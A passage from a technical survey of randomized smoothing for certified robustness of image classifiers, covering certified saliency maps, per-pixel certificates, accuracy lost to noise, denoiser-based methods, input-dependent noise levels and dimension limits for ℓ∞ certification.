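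Levine and colleagues attacked the maps directly on CIFAR-10. The relaxed sparsified maps kept far more of their top pixels than ordinary SmoothGrad maps did. Squared SmoothGrad did equally well even though its certificates on ImageNet were practically zero, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a map is easy to manipulate.

### The route through Rényi divergence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, extended Li and colleagues' divergence argument from predictions to explanation maps. They call a map β-top-k robust at size L if at least a fraction β of its k highest pixels stay among the k highest under every perturbation up to size L. The pixels' scores and their order within the top k may change.

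Their method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, ranks the pixels in each noisy map and awards v_j points to the pixel at rank j, where v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … and the points sum to 1. The final map shows each pixel's average points over the noisy maps. Sparsified SmoothGrad corresponds to giving every pixel above a cutoff equal points and the rest none. Liu and colleagues use a smooth curve instead, so a pixel just above the cutoff gets only slightly more points than one just below it.

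The averaged points also form a probability distribution. If we draw a noisy copy, pick a rank j with probability v_j, and select the pixel at that rank, then a pixel's score is the probability of selecting it. The argument of Li and colleagues therefore applies with pixels in place of classes. A perturbation of length L can still cause a Rényi divergence of at most aL²/(2σ²), for any order a above 1. Only the divergence needed for a successful attack is different.

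For the overlap to fall below β, at least k₀ pixels must leave the top k, where k₀ is (1 − β)k rounded down, plus 1. The smallest change that does this gives equal scores to the k₀ lowest-scoring pixels inside the top k and the k₀ highest-scoring pixels outside it. This requires a divergence of at least −ln(2k₀M + S), where M is a generalised mean of the original scores of those 2k₀ pixels and S is the sum of all the other scores.

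The map is robust if aL²/(2σ²) is below this value for at least one order a. For k = 1, the formula is the one Li and colleagues derived for predictions. It has the same weakness. In the six-pixel example, with a third of a point for each of the top three ranks, it guarantees complete overlap only up to a length of about 0.036, less than half the 0.075 from the comparison of ranks.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on VGG-16 with photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, in which people have marked the positions of objects. The attack could change each input number by about 0.03. With 50 noisy copies, the new method kept about 10% more of the top pixels than Sparsified SmoothGrad. With 30 copies, the new method kept 66% and Sparsified SmoothGrad kept 57%. With 15 copies, the figures were 61% and 48%. Ties probably explain part of the advantage with few copies. Five sparsified maps can give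 a pixel only six different averages, so thousands of pixels share the same score. The new maps also placed more of their top pixels on the marked objects, even when Liu and colleagues used ordinary SmoothGrad scores to break the ties in the sparsified maps.

The attack in these tests was built against the plain gradient map and then applied to both smoothed methods. An attack built against the smoothed maps might do more damage, so the 10% gain is evidence only about transferred attacks.

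The paper's theoretical limits for these ℓ∞ attacks guarantee overlaps of 67%, 51% and 27% for changes of up to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 per input number. They have a more serious problem, because the proof computes the divergence between original and shifted noise for one input number, then uses that value for the whole image. The divergences of independent noise entries add up, so if the attacker shifts all 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 image, the total is 150,528 times as large and the guarantee disappears. This objection comes from a check made for this report, not from a published correction. It doesn't affect the bound for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 perturbations, where the divergence depends only on the total length of the shift.

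Later work also tried other kinds of noise. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses uniform noise. It describes its method as the first valid smoothing certificate for attributions, but Levine and colleagues had published one five years earlier.

### One decision per pixel

A guaranteed overlap of 60% does not show which 60% of the pixels are safe. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify each pixel separately. They treat the map as a segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel of an image a class such as "road" or "car". Here the classes are "important" for the top K% of the map and "not important" for the rest.

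A certificate for segmentation already existed. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, first considered treating each complete labelling of the image as one class. This fails because a single changed pixel makes a different class, so no labelling wins many votes. Certifying every pixel and reporting the smallest radius fails too, since one unstable pixel spoils the result for the whole image. They therefore fixed a threshold τ of at least one half and allowed the method to abstain on individual pixels. (This τ is a share of votes, unlike the fraction of pixels in Sparsified SmoothGrad.) A pixel keeps its most frequent label if the label's share of the noisy votes exceeds τ, and the certified radius for all such pixels is

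R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

In the six-pixel example, a threshold of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27. A and B count as important because their shares exceed 0.75. E and F count as not important because they fall outside the top three in 80% and 90% of the noisy maps. The method abstains on C and D. It therefore identifies which pixels are safe, at a much larger radius than the 0.1 used for the overlap.

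The theorem of Fischer and colleagues is worded slightly too strongly. It states that the method returns the same label everywhere within the radius, but the table shows that a perturbation of length 0.1 can lower B's share to 0.72. That is below the threshold, so the method would abstain. The proof establishes that B's share stays above one half up to the radius of 0.27. A certified pixel therefore cannot switch from important to not important, but it can become an abstention.

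### Testing 50,000 pixels at once

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and each needs its own statistical test. If each test had a 0.1% chance of certifying a pixel wrongly, an image could have about 50 wrong certificates. Fischer and colleagues therefore control the probability of even one error in the whole image. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does this with the simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability α by the number of tests. The correction requires no extra runs of the model because all pixels share the same noisy copies, but each pixel needs stronger evidence to be certified.

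Anani and colleagues adopt the sampling procedure of Fischer and colleagues, with 100 noisy copies, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. If only one pixel were tested, 89 votes out of 100 would be enough to conclude that the true share exceeds 0.75. The Bonferroni correction for 50,176 pixels raises the requirement to 96 votes. The procedure therefore usually abstains on a pixel with a true share of 0.85, although it would certify that pixel with more samples.

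The same calculation explains why every method's certified share fell to zero when they raised the threshold to 0.95. If the true share is exactly 0.95, all 100 copies vote the same way with probability 0.6%, which exceeds even the uncorrected limit of 0.1%. With the Bonferroni correction, certifying any pixel at this threshold would take at least 346 copies.

### Twelve explanation methods compared

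The certificate uses only the map that a method returns for each noisy image, so it works for any explanation method, even one that computes no gradients. Anani and colleagues compared twelve methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Five of the methods pass information backwards through the network, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score back over the pixels by fixed rules. Another five, such as Grad-CAM, weight the activations of an internal layer. The last two hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides one mask across the image, while RISE averages over 6,000 random masks. The study omitted LRP and one of the activation methods for the transformer.

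The main tests used noise of σ = 0.15 and 100 images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 both classified with high confidence. This noise level gives a radius of 0.10, enough to change one colour value by about 26 brightness steps. Other tests used radii of 0.17 and 0.22. Anani and colleagues computed each map both at the input pixels and at the network's last spatial layer, where the map is coarser and must be enlarged to the image's size.

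They measured three things:

- **Stability:** the share of pixels with a certified label of either kind.
- **Localisation:** the share of certified important pixels that fall in the correct quarter of a 2 by 2 grid of images from different classes. Random placement would score 25%. The test used 100 such grids.
- **Effect of deletion:** how quickly the network's confidence falls after the removal of certified important pixels, starting with the highest-ranked.

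At the input layer, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP came second. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input had almost none. For the plain gradient, the certified map is essentially Sparsified SmoothGrad with a threshold added. Sparsified SmoothGrad therefore had useful guarantees at a length of 0.03 but almost none at 0.10, though the small number of samples may partly explain this.

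RISE, LRP and Occlusion located the correct image almost perfectly when the important class was limited to the top 10% of pixels. Removing the certified pixels of LRP and RISE also lowered ResNet-18's confidence fastest at the input layer. The plain gradient also scored well on localisation at that layer, but only a handful of its pixels had certificates, so the score is weak evidence about the map as a whole. Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance of the three measures. RISE's stability takes a lot of computation, since 100 noisy maps with 6,000 masks each require 600,000 runs of the network for one image.

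Most methods had more certified pixels at the last layer, and abstentions generally increased with the radius. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were exceptions on the convolutional networks. Their last-layer maps showed nearly the same grid-like pattern for every input, so almost every pixel was stable at every radius tested, but their localisation was no better than chance.

The certificate guarantees only that the smoothed, sparsified map is stable under small perturbations. It does not show that the network uses the highlighted pixels, and a method that returned the same picture for every image would pass perfectly. It also does not protect the original, unsmoothed map, which an attacker can still change. The deletion test, which is meant to check whether the pixels matter, can also mislead. Removing the pixels that the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted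 at the last layer sharply lowered the network's confidence, even though those pixels were in the wrong places. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the grid-shaped holes that deletion leaves in the image, which disrupt the prediction wherever they fall.

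## Accuracy lost to the noise, and what has been won back (since 2019)

The certified radius of a prediction is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so at a fixed vote share p_A it grows in proportion to the noise level σ. But noise also makes an image harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 made larger certified radii possible but lowered the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

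Three effects contribute to this loss. Noise destroys some of the information in the image. A base model trained on clean images has never learned to classify noisy ones. Averaging also moves the decision boundaries, and would do so even if the base model labelled every point correctly.

### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

Noise removes information from an image, and no training method can recover it. If two images of different classes lie a distance D apart and a base model receives a noisy copy of one of them, picked at random, its chance of naming the right class is at most Φ(D/(2σ)). For D = 1, this limit is 98% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1. With only two images, the right class can still win the vote at both, and the certified radius can be D/2 at every noise level. But when many images of other classes lie nearby, the right class can get less than half of the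 votes, and CERTIFY then abstains.

The effect of unfamiliar inputs is easier to measure. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) smoothed networks trained only on clean images and computed the accuracy for each class. Accuracy for the median ImageNet class fell from 78% without noise to 52% at σ = 0.12, 10% at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 98% for one of the ten classes and zero for at least eight, because the smoothed model put nearly every image in the same class. When the base model was trained on noisy images, accuracy at this noise level ranged from 46% for the worst class to 84% for the best. Training on noisy images therefore removes most of this part of the loss.

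### How averaging can remove a class

The remaining effect does not depend on training. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base model correctly assigns everything between −1 and 1 to class 1 and everything else to class 0. Class 1 keeps a majority at the centre of any such interval only if the interval is wider than about 1.35σ, which here means σ < 1.48. Class 1's vote share is highest at the centre, so above this noise level the smoothed model never predicts class 1.

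The region shrinks before it disappears:

| σ | Class 1's vote share at the centre | Half-width of the smoothed region | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none | none |

In this example more noise makes the certified radius smaller, because the vote share falls faster than σ rises.

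Mohapatra and colleagues analyse the same effect in more dimensions. They prove that, with c classes, a class that occupies a ball of radius R in d dimensions disappears once σ exceeds R√(c/d). For two classes and R = 1, the exact threshold is about 0.65 in three dimensions and 0.14 in fifty. Noise typically moves an input by σ√d, so most noisy copies land outside the ball unless its radius is about that large. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 1 would disappear at σ = 0.018.

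All images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fit in a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues note that if the base model's region for a class stays inside this ball, no image of that class can be certified once σ reaches 0.71, whatever the dimension. Yet at σ = 1 Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of their ImageNet test images at radius 3, so the regions their network learned must extend well beyond the range of valid images. This is plausible because the network was trained on noisy images, which have many pixel values outside 0 to 1.

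Smoothing can also shrink an unbounded region. Suppose class 1 is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. At the corner, it receives only a quarter of the votes. Along the diagonal, where both coordinates equal t, its share reaches one half when Φ(t/σ)² = 0.5, which gives t = 0.545σ. The corner of the smoothed region therefore moves inward by 0.77σ, and the surrounding class gains the area. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the tip of any cone moves inward in proportion to σ. With two classes, the same happens to every region that fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space.

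If some classes occupy more compact regions than others, smoothing should affect them unequally. With noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for cats and 92% for cars at σ = 0.12. At σ = 1, the lowest accuracy was 22%, again for cats, and the highest was 68%, for ships. These gaps fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of moved boundaries, since noise may also hide the details that distinguish cats from other animals.

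*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) separates the effects better by training networks with noise on MNIST digits whose labels are random. To fit such labels, a network has to give neighbouring images different classes, which takes many small regions. Even on the training images, accuracy was always lower with smoothing than without it. The network was the same in both cases, so averaging caused it to misclassify images whose labels it had learned.

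### Training the base model for the vote

Training with noise has been the standard method since 2019. It replaces each training image with a noisy copy and keeps the original label. This minimises the average of −log F(x + ε), where F is the score of the correct class. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least −log E[F(x + ε)], the loss of the soft-smoothed model, so lowering it also lowers an upper bound on the loss that matters.

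However, the classifier that is most accurate on single noisy copies does not always produce the most accurate smoothed model. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 and belong to class A, while a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all in class B. At σ = 1, the most accurate rule for single noisy copies is to answer A within 1.09 of zero. This rule classifies 60.3% of the copies correctly, but it answers B for only 48% of the noisy copies of each B input, so the smoothed model gets every B input wrong. With a cutoff of 0.9, accuracy on single copies drops slightly to 60.0%, but the rule is right on 63% of the copies of each A input and 57% of the copies of each B input, so the smoothed model classifies every input correctly.

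Mohapatra and colleagues call this a problem of inconsistent learning objectives. They also tested whether training on a larger number of noisy copies of each image would help. At σ = 0.25, using ten copies instead of one raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class from 55% to 68%, but using fifty lowered it to 48%. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on the worst class fell to zero with fifty copies.

Salman and colleagues instead trained on the inputs where the smoothed model was weakest. For each training image, their method takes these steps:

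1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors.
2. Average the softmax scores of the correct class over the noisy copies.
3. Use the gradient of the logarithm of this average to move the image towards a lower score, for several steps and within a chosen ℓ2 distance.
4. Add the same noise vectors to the altered image and update the base model's weights on these copies, with the original label.

The attack targets the soft-smoothed model, but the final certificate comes from hard votes and the usual CERTIFY procedure, so the guarantee holds even if the attack misses the worst perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base model alone, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

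Salman and colleagues used the same network architectures as Cohen and colleagues, so the differences in accuracy mostly reflect the training method. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 61% to 73% at radius 0.25 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Combining pre-training with additional unlabelled images raised the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 0.25 to 81% but did not help at radius 1.

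Consistency training, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, rewards agreement between noisy copies without attacking anything. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write the term it adds to the training loss as

λ E[KL(f̂(x) ‖ f(x + ε))] + η H(f̂(x)),

where f̂(x) is the average output over the noise, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy. The divergence is large when single copies disagree with the average, and the entropy is large when the average is undecided. The weights λ and η set how much each part counts. Greater agreement raises the top class's vote share and with it the certified radius.

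Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, quote ImageNet results in which consistency training raises certified accuracy over plain noise training from 49% to 50% at radius 0.5 and from 37% to 44% at radius 1. MACER, which trains directly for a larger certified radius, and ensembling, which averages several base models so that the votes vary less, both reached 57% at radius 0.5 and 43% to 45% at radius 1. At radius 1, the three methods are within two points of one another despite their quite different approaches.

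### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Retraining a large network is expensive, and sometimes its owner does not release the weights. In 2020 Salman, Sun and others proposed denoised smoothing, which places a denoising network in front of an unchanged classifier. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the image, and the classifier labels the result. For certification, the two networks together count as the base model. The smoothing theorem holds for any base model, so no new proof is needed.

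The early denoisers recovered only part of the loss. Fu and Wang quote certified accuracies on ImageNet of 33% at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1, compared with 49% and 37% for a network trained on noisy images. The method also required a separate denoiser for each noise level.

In a paper first released in 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced these denoisers with a pretrained diffusion model. Such a model learns to generate images by estimating the originals of pictures with added Gaussian noise. Its training covers a wide range of noise levels, so one model works for any σ in that range. Carlini and colleagues denoise each noisy copy in a single step, then pass it to an ordinary classifier. According to Fu and Wang, this method reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.

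The networks were also much larger. Sun and colleagues report 552 million parameters for the denoiser and 305 million for the classifier, while the ResNet-50 of the 2019 experiments has about 26 million. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that the denoiser's advantage almost disappeared on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with small convolutional classifiers and no extra training data. The diffusion denoiser certified 37.5% of the images at radius 0.25 and 30.7% at radius 0.5, while consistency training certified 36.9% and 31.5%. Much of the improvement on full-size images therefore probably comes from the stronger classifier, which the denoiser makes usable without retraining.

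Large classifiers can also learn to handle noise themselves. Fu and Wang fine-tuned a vision transformer on noisy images by adding small matrices to its layers and training only those. They trained 81,000 parameters instead of the full 86.6 million. On ImageNet, the diffusion denoiser still did slightly better. Their main table lists their own results by noise level but other methods' results by radius, so the two cannot be compared directly.

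Chen and colleagues removed the separate classifier. Their diffusion model can estimate a clean image with or without a class label as input. To classify a noisy copy, they first estimate the clean image without a label. They then add more noise to the copy, make a new estimate for each possible label, and measure how far each one is from the first estimate. They sum these errors over many noise levels, with weights, and choose the label with the smallest total. This works because the error approximates how improbable the image would be if it belonged to that class.

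On CIFAR-10 the method certified 82.2% of the images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at radius 0.5 and 54.5% at radius 0.75, without extra training data. The previous best figures in the same comparison, from a diffusion method that used extra data, were 76.6%, 64.6% and 50.4%. With 512 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points, so the smallest gain, at radius 0.75, is uncertain.

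Certifying one image takes 10,000 noisy copies, each run at 1,000 noise levels for each of ten classes, or a hundred million runs of the diffusion model. Chen and colleagues give the total as a billion, ten times as many. A version with only 100 noise levels still reached 80.7% at radius 0.25. For the small ImageNet pictures, they reduced the computation by using the same noise for every class and ruling out unlikely classes early. They certified 38.3% of those images at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1.

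### A noise level for each image

No single noise level σ suits every image. An image near a decision boundary needs little noise to stay on the correct side, while one far from any boundary could have a larger certified radius with more noise. Several papers from 2020 and 2021 therefore chose σ separately for each test image, for instance to maximize the certified radius. They reported large gains, but *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that their certificates were invalid.

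The standard theorem compares the votes at x and at x + δ under the same σ. If the rule chooses a different σ at x + δ, the theorem does not cover the prediction made there. In the interval example, suppose the rule chooses σ = 0.5 at x = 0 and σ = 2 at x = 0.2. At x = 0, the smoothed model predicts class 1 with 95% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.85. At x = 0.2, class 1 receives only 38% of the votes, so a perturbation of 0.2 changes the prediction even though it is within that radius.

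Súkeník and colleagues repair the proof for a varying σ by deriving the correct certificate for two different noise levels, where the most fragile base model has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. In high dimension, this certificate allows σ to vary very little. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise vectors have lengths of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, with a spread of only about 0.3. A base model could therefore use the length to give different answers at the two noise levels, even for the same image. A certificate that uses only the votes has to allow for such a base model.

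Súkeník and colleagues calculate how far the noise level can drop from one point to another before certification becomes impossible. If the top class has 99.9% of the votes, the lower level must be at least 0.953 times the higher one on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 times on ImageNet. The permitted relative difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Certifying a useful distance between the points requires the levels to be even closer.

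Their own method sets the noise level from an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, and lets the noise level change by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy over a fixed σ when σ was 0.12 or 0.25, mainly at radii near the sampling ceiling, but generally not when σ was 0.5. Neither ordinary accuracy nor the differences between classes changed significantly. Numerical problems prevented the method's use on ImageNet.

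A certificate stays valid without these limits if σ is constant across the certified ball, because all inputs in the ball then use the same smoothed model and the standard theorem applies. Some earlier methods achieved this by storing a region with its own σ around each test image. The prediction for a new image could then depend on which images the system had already processed.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, avoids the stored regions by using two smoothed models. The first, a variance estimator, is a classifier whose classes are noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Sun and colleagues smooth it with a fixed amount of noise, so CERTIFY can compute a radius R_σ within which its choice stays the same. The second model, a classifier smoothed at the chosen level, gives the prediction and a second radius, R_c. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two. Each certificate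 fails with probability at most α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α, even if the failures are related.

Either the Lipschitz proof or the Neyman–Pearson lemma is enough to allow this freedom, because both compare two inputs under the same σ, although Sun and colleagues attribute it to their use of the Lipschitz proof instead of the lemma. Their result does not contradict that of Súkeník and colleagues, which concerns noise levels that vary within the certified ball.

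To train the estimator, they compute each training image's certified radius at every candidate noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. Softmax turns these radii into target probabilities, so a poor choice is penalized more when the radii differ greatly. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give targets of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. They also add a consistency term to enlarge the estimator's own radius, then fine-tune the classifier on the noise levels the estimator chooses.

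The table shows their ImageNet results as certified accuracy in per cent. All four rows use the same kind of diffusion denoiser, and the last two include fine-tuning. Multiscale smoothing, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels in turn and uses the largest one that yields a certificate:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
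| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale smoothing | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual smoothing combines good accuracy at small radii with some guarantees at radius 2, which neither fixed noise level does. But a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more images at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1 certifies more at radius 2. Dual smoothing is therefore useful when the radius isn't known in advance and one model has to cover the whole range. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image with dual smoothing and 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ, both with 10,000 noisy copies.

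### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (May 2026), Dhar, Xia and colleagues claim further gains from adding randomness inside the network as well as to the input. They build their network, HyCAS, from blocks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and state that a stack of such blocks has the same limit. This is not true in general, since two blocks that each double a change will together quadruple it.

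The results appear to depend on this limit. At σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues certify 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2, although a radius certified from 100,000 votes cannot exceed 0.95 at that noise level. Their baseline is also questionable. For noise training at σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, they list certified accuracy of 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5.

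The next table gives certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet images, in per cent. A dash means that the comparison used here has no figure for that radius:

| Method | Work | Networks and data | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Adversarial training | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 56 | 43 | 28 |
| Consistency training | Jeong and Shin, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 50 | 44 | – |
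| Trained denoiser | Salman, Sun and others, 2020 | small denoiser, fixed classifier | 33 | 14 | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 857 million parameters, extra data | 71.1 | 54.3 | – |
| Dual smoothing | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | as above, plus a ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| HyCAS (certificate in doubt) | Dhar and colleagues, 2026 | convolutional network | 55.6 | 41.1 | 24.8 |

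For CIFAR-10, the figures are:

| Method | Work | Networks and data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-110 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Adversarial training | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-110 | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| The same with unlabelled images | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-110, extra data | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
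| Consistency training | Jeong and Shin, 2020 | no extra data | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| Trained denoiser | Salman, Sun and others, 2020 | fixed classifier | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 137 million parameters, extra data | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | Chen and colleagues, 2024 | one diffusion model, no extra data | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
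| Dual smoothing | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | as for the diffusion denoiser, plus a ResNet-110 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | – |
| HyCAS (certificate in doubt) | Dhar and colleagues, 2026 | convolutional network | 70.1 | 56.7 | 44.3 | 36.8 |

Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because most rows use the best model at each radius, often with a different σ, while dual smoothing uses one system throughout. The number of noisy copies also varies, and 10,000 copies give smaller radii than 100,000. Second-hand figures can differ from the originals too. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, Salman and colleagues report 73%, but Chen and colleagues list 68%.

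On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% in 2019 to 71% with the diffusion denoiser, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 result exceeds that. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the best figure with extra data allowed has barely risen since 2019, from 81% to 82%, but the diffusion classifier reaches 82% without extra data. At radius 1, these comparisons show no visible progress. Adversarial training with unlabelled images certified 40% in 2019, and the diffusion classifier certified 38% five years later with far more computation.

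## Limits set by dimension and by the shape of the perturbation (since 2020)

A certified radius from Gaussian noise limits the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation. Attack research more often limits the ℓ∞ norm, which lets an attacker change every pixel value, but each only slightly. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) call the ℓ∞ setting the most standard and mention limits of 8 or 16 brightness steps per pixel.

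Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because the density of the noise at a point depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the noise doesn't change its distribution, so only the length of a perturbation matters, not its direction.

If no entry changes by more than ε, the perturbation has a length of at most ε√d, and it reaches that length when every entry changes by ε. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. Salman and colleagues certified ℓ∞ robustness in this way. For colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the conversion gives:

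| Image size | Inputs d | Brightness steps guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 56 by 56 | 9,408 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.66 | 12.2 |

On a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.0026 in every number, which is less than one brightness step. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so an attacker who must supply such a file and stay within that limit cannot change anything. Guaranteeing robustness to changes of up to 8 steps would require σ of at least 3.2, because the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ with 100,000 noisy copies. The highest noise level Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet was σ = 1, which already made the images much harder to classify.

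### Replacing the Gaussian

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms. They were right about the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) draw each noise entry uniformly from −λ to λ. If the correct class has vote share p, the ℓ1 radius is λ(2p − 1), regardless of the number of inputs.

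Smoothing with uniform noise certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4, which is enough to change four colour values completely. The previous best method, which used Laplace noise, certified 40% and 14%. Training the network to give similar outputs for an image and its noisy copy raised the figures for uniform noise to 55% and 39%.

No similar improvement followed for the ℓ∞ norm. In early 2020 three groups independently published results that explain why, under different assumptions.

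Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise entries are independent draws from one symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof constructs a base model that is easy to attack. With two classes and the ℓ∞ norm, it takes four steps:

1. Let the base model predict class A when the sum of the input's entries is below a cutoff, and the other class otherwise. Measure the sum from its value at x, and place the cutoff s so that A receives a share p_A of the noisy votes.
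2. The sum of d independent noise entries has standard deviation σ√d, because positive and negative entries partly cancel. By Chebyshev's inequality, s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)).
3. An attacker who raises every entry by ε moves the sum by εd. These changes all have the same sign, so nothing cancels.
4. The smoothed prediction changes once εd exceeds s. No certificate based on the votes can therefore guarantee an ℓ∞ radius above σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

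The attack grows in proportion to d and the noise in proportion to √d, so the attack outgrows the noise by a factor of √d, the same factor that is lost in the Gaussian conversion. For a general ℓp norm with p above 2, the lost factor is d^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the limit does not depend on dimension.

The limit also shows that a better choice of noise can gain little. At p_A = 0.9, no distribution of this kind can certify more than 1.75 times the ℓ∞ radius that Gaussian noise certifies with the same σ. For a 224 by 224 image and σ = 0.5, the radius is at most 0.73 of a brightness step, compared with 0.42 for Gaussian noise. At p_A = 0.99 the ratio is 3.0, and it keeps growing as the vote share approaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a second limit for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. This limit stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian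 radius even as the vote share approaches 1.

Uniform noise works very well for the ℓ1 norm but especially badly for the ℓ∞ norm, where its radius is below 2√3σ/d, or 0.006 of a brightness step for a 224 by 224 image at σ = 1. Kumar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that, at a fixed σ, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often the base model returned the correct class. This suggests that changing the shape would not allow a larger σ, and so a larger radius, without losing accuracy.

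Blum and colleagues drop the assumption that noise entries are independent. They consider any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible base model, provided the top class leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the votes. Such noise must look nearly the same before and after any permitted shift, since otherwise some base model could detect the shift and change its answer. They apply this to at least d/2 perpendicular shifts of length ε√d and add up the noise that each direction requires. For 99% of the entries, the variance must grow at least in proportion to

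ε²d(1 − δ)/δ².

Blum and colleagues conclude that, because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually overwhelms the image. They also conclude that smoothing can do little better than certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d.

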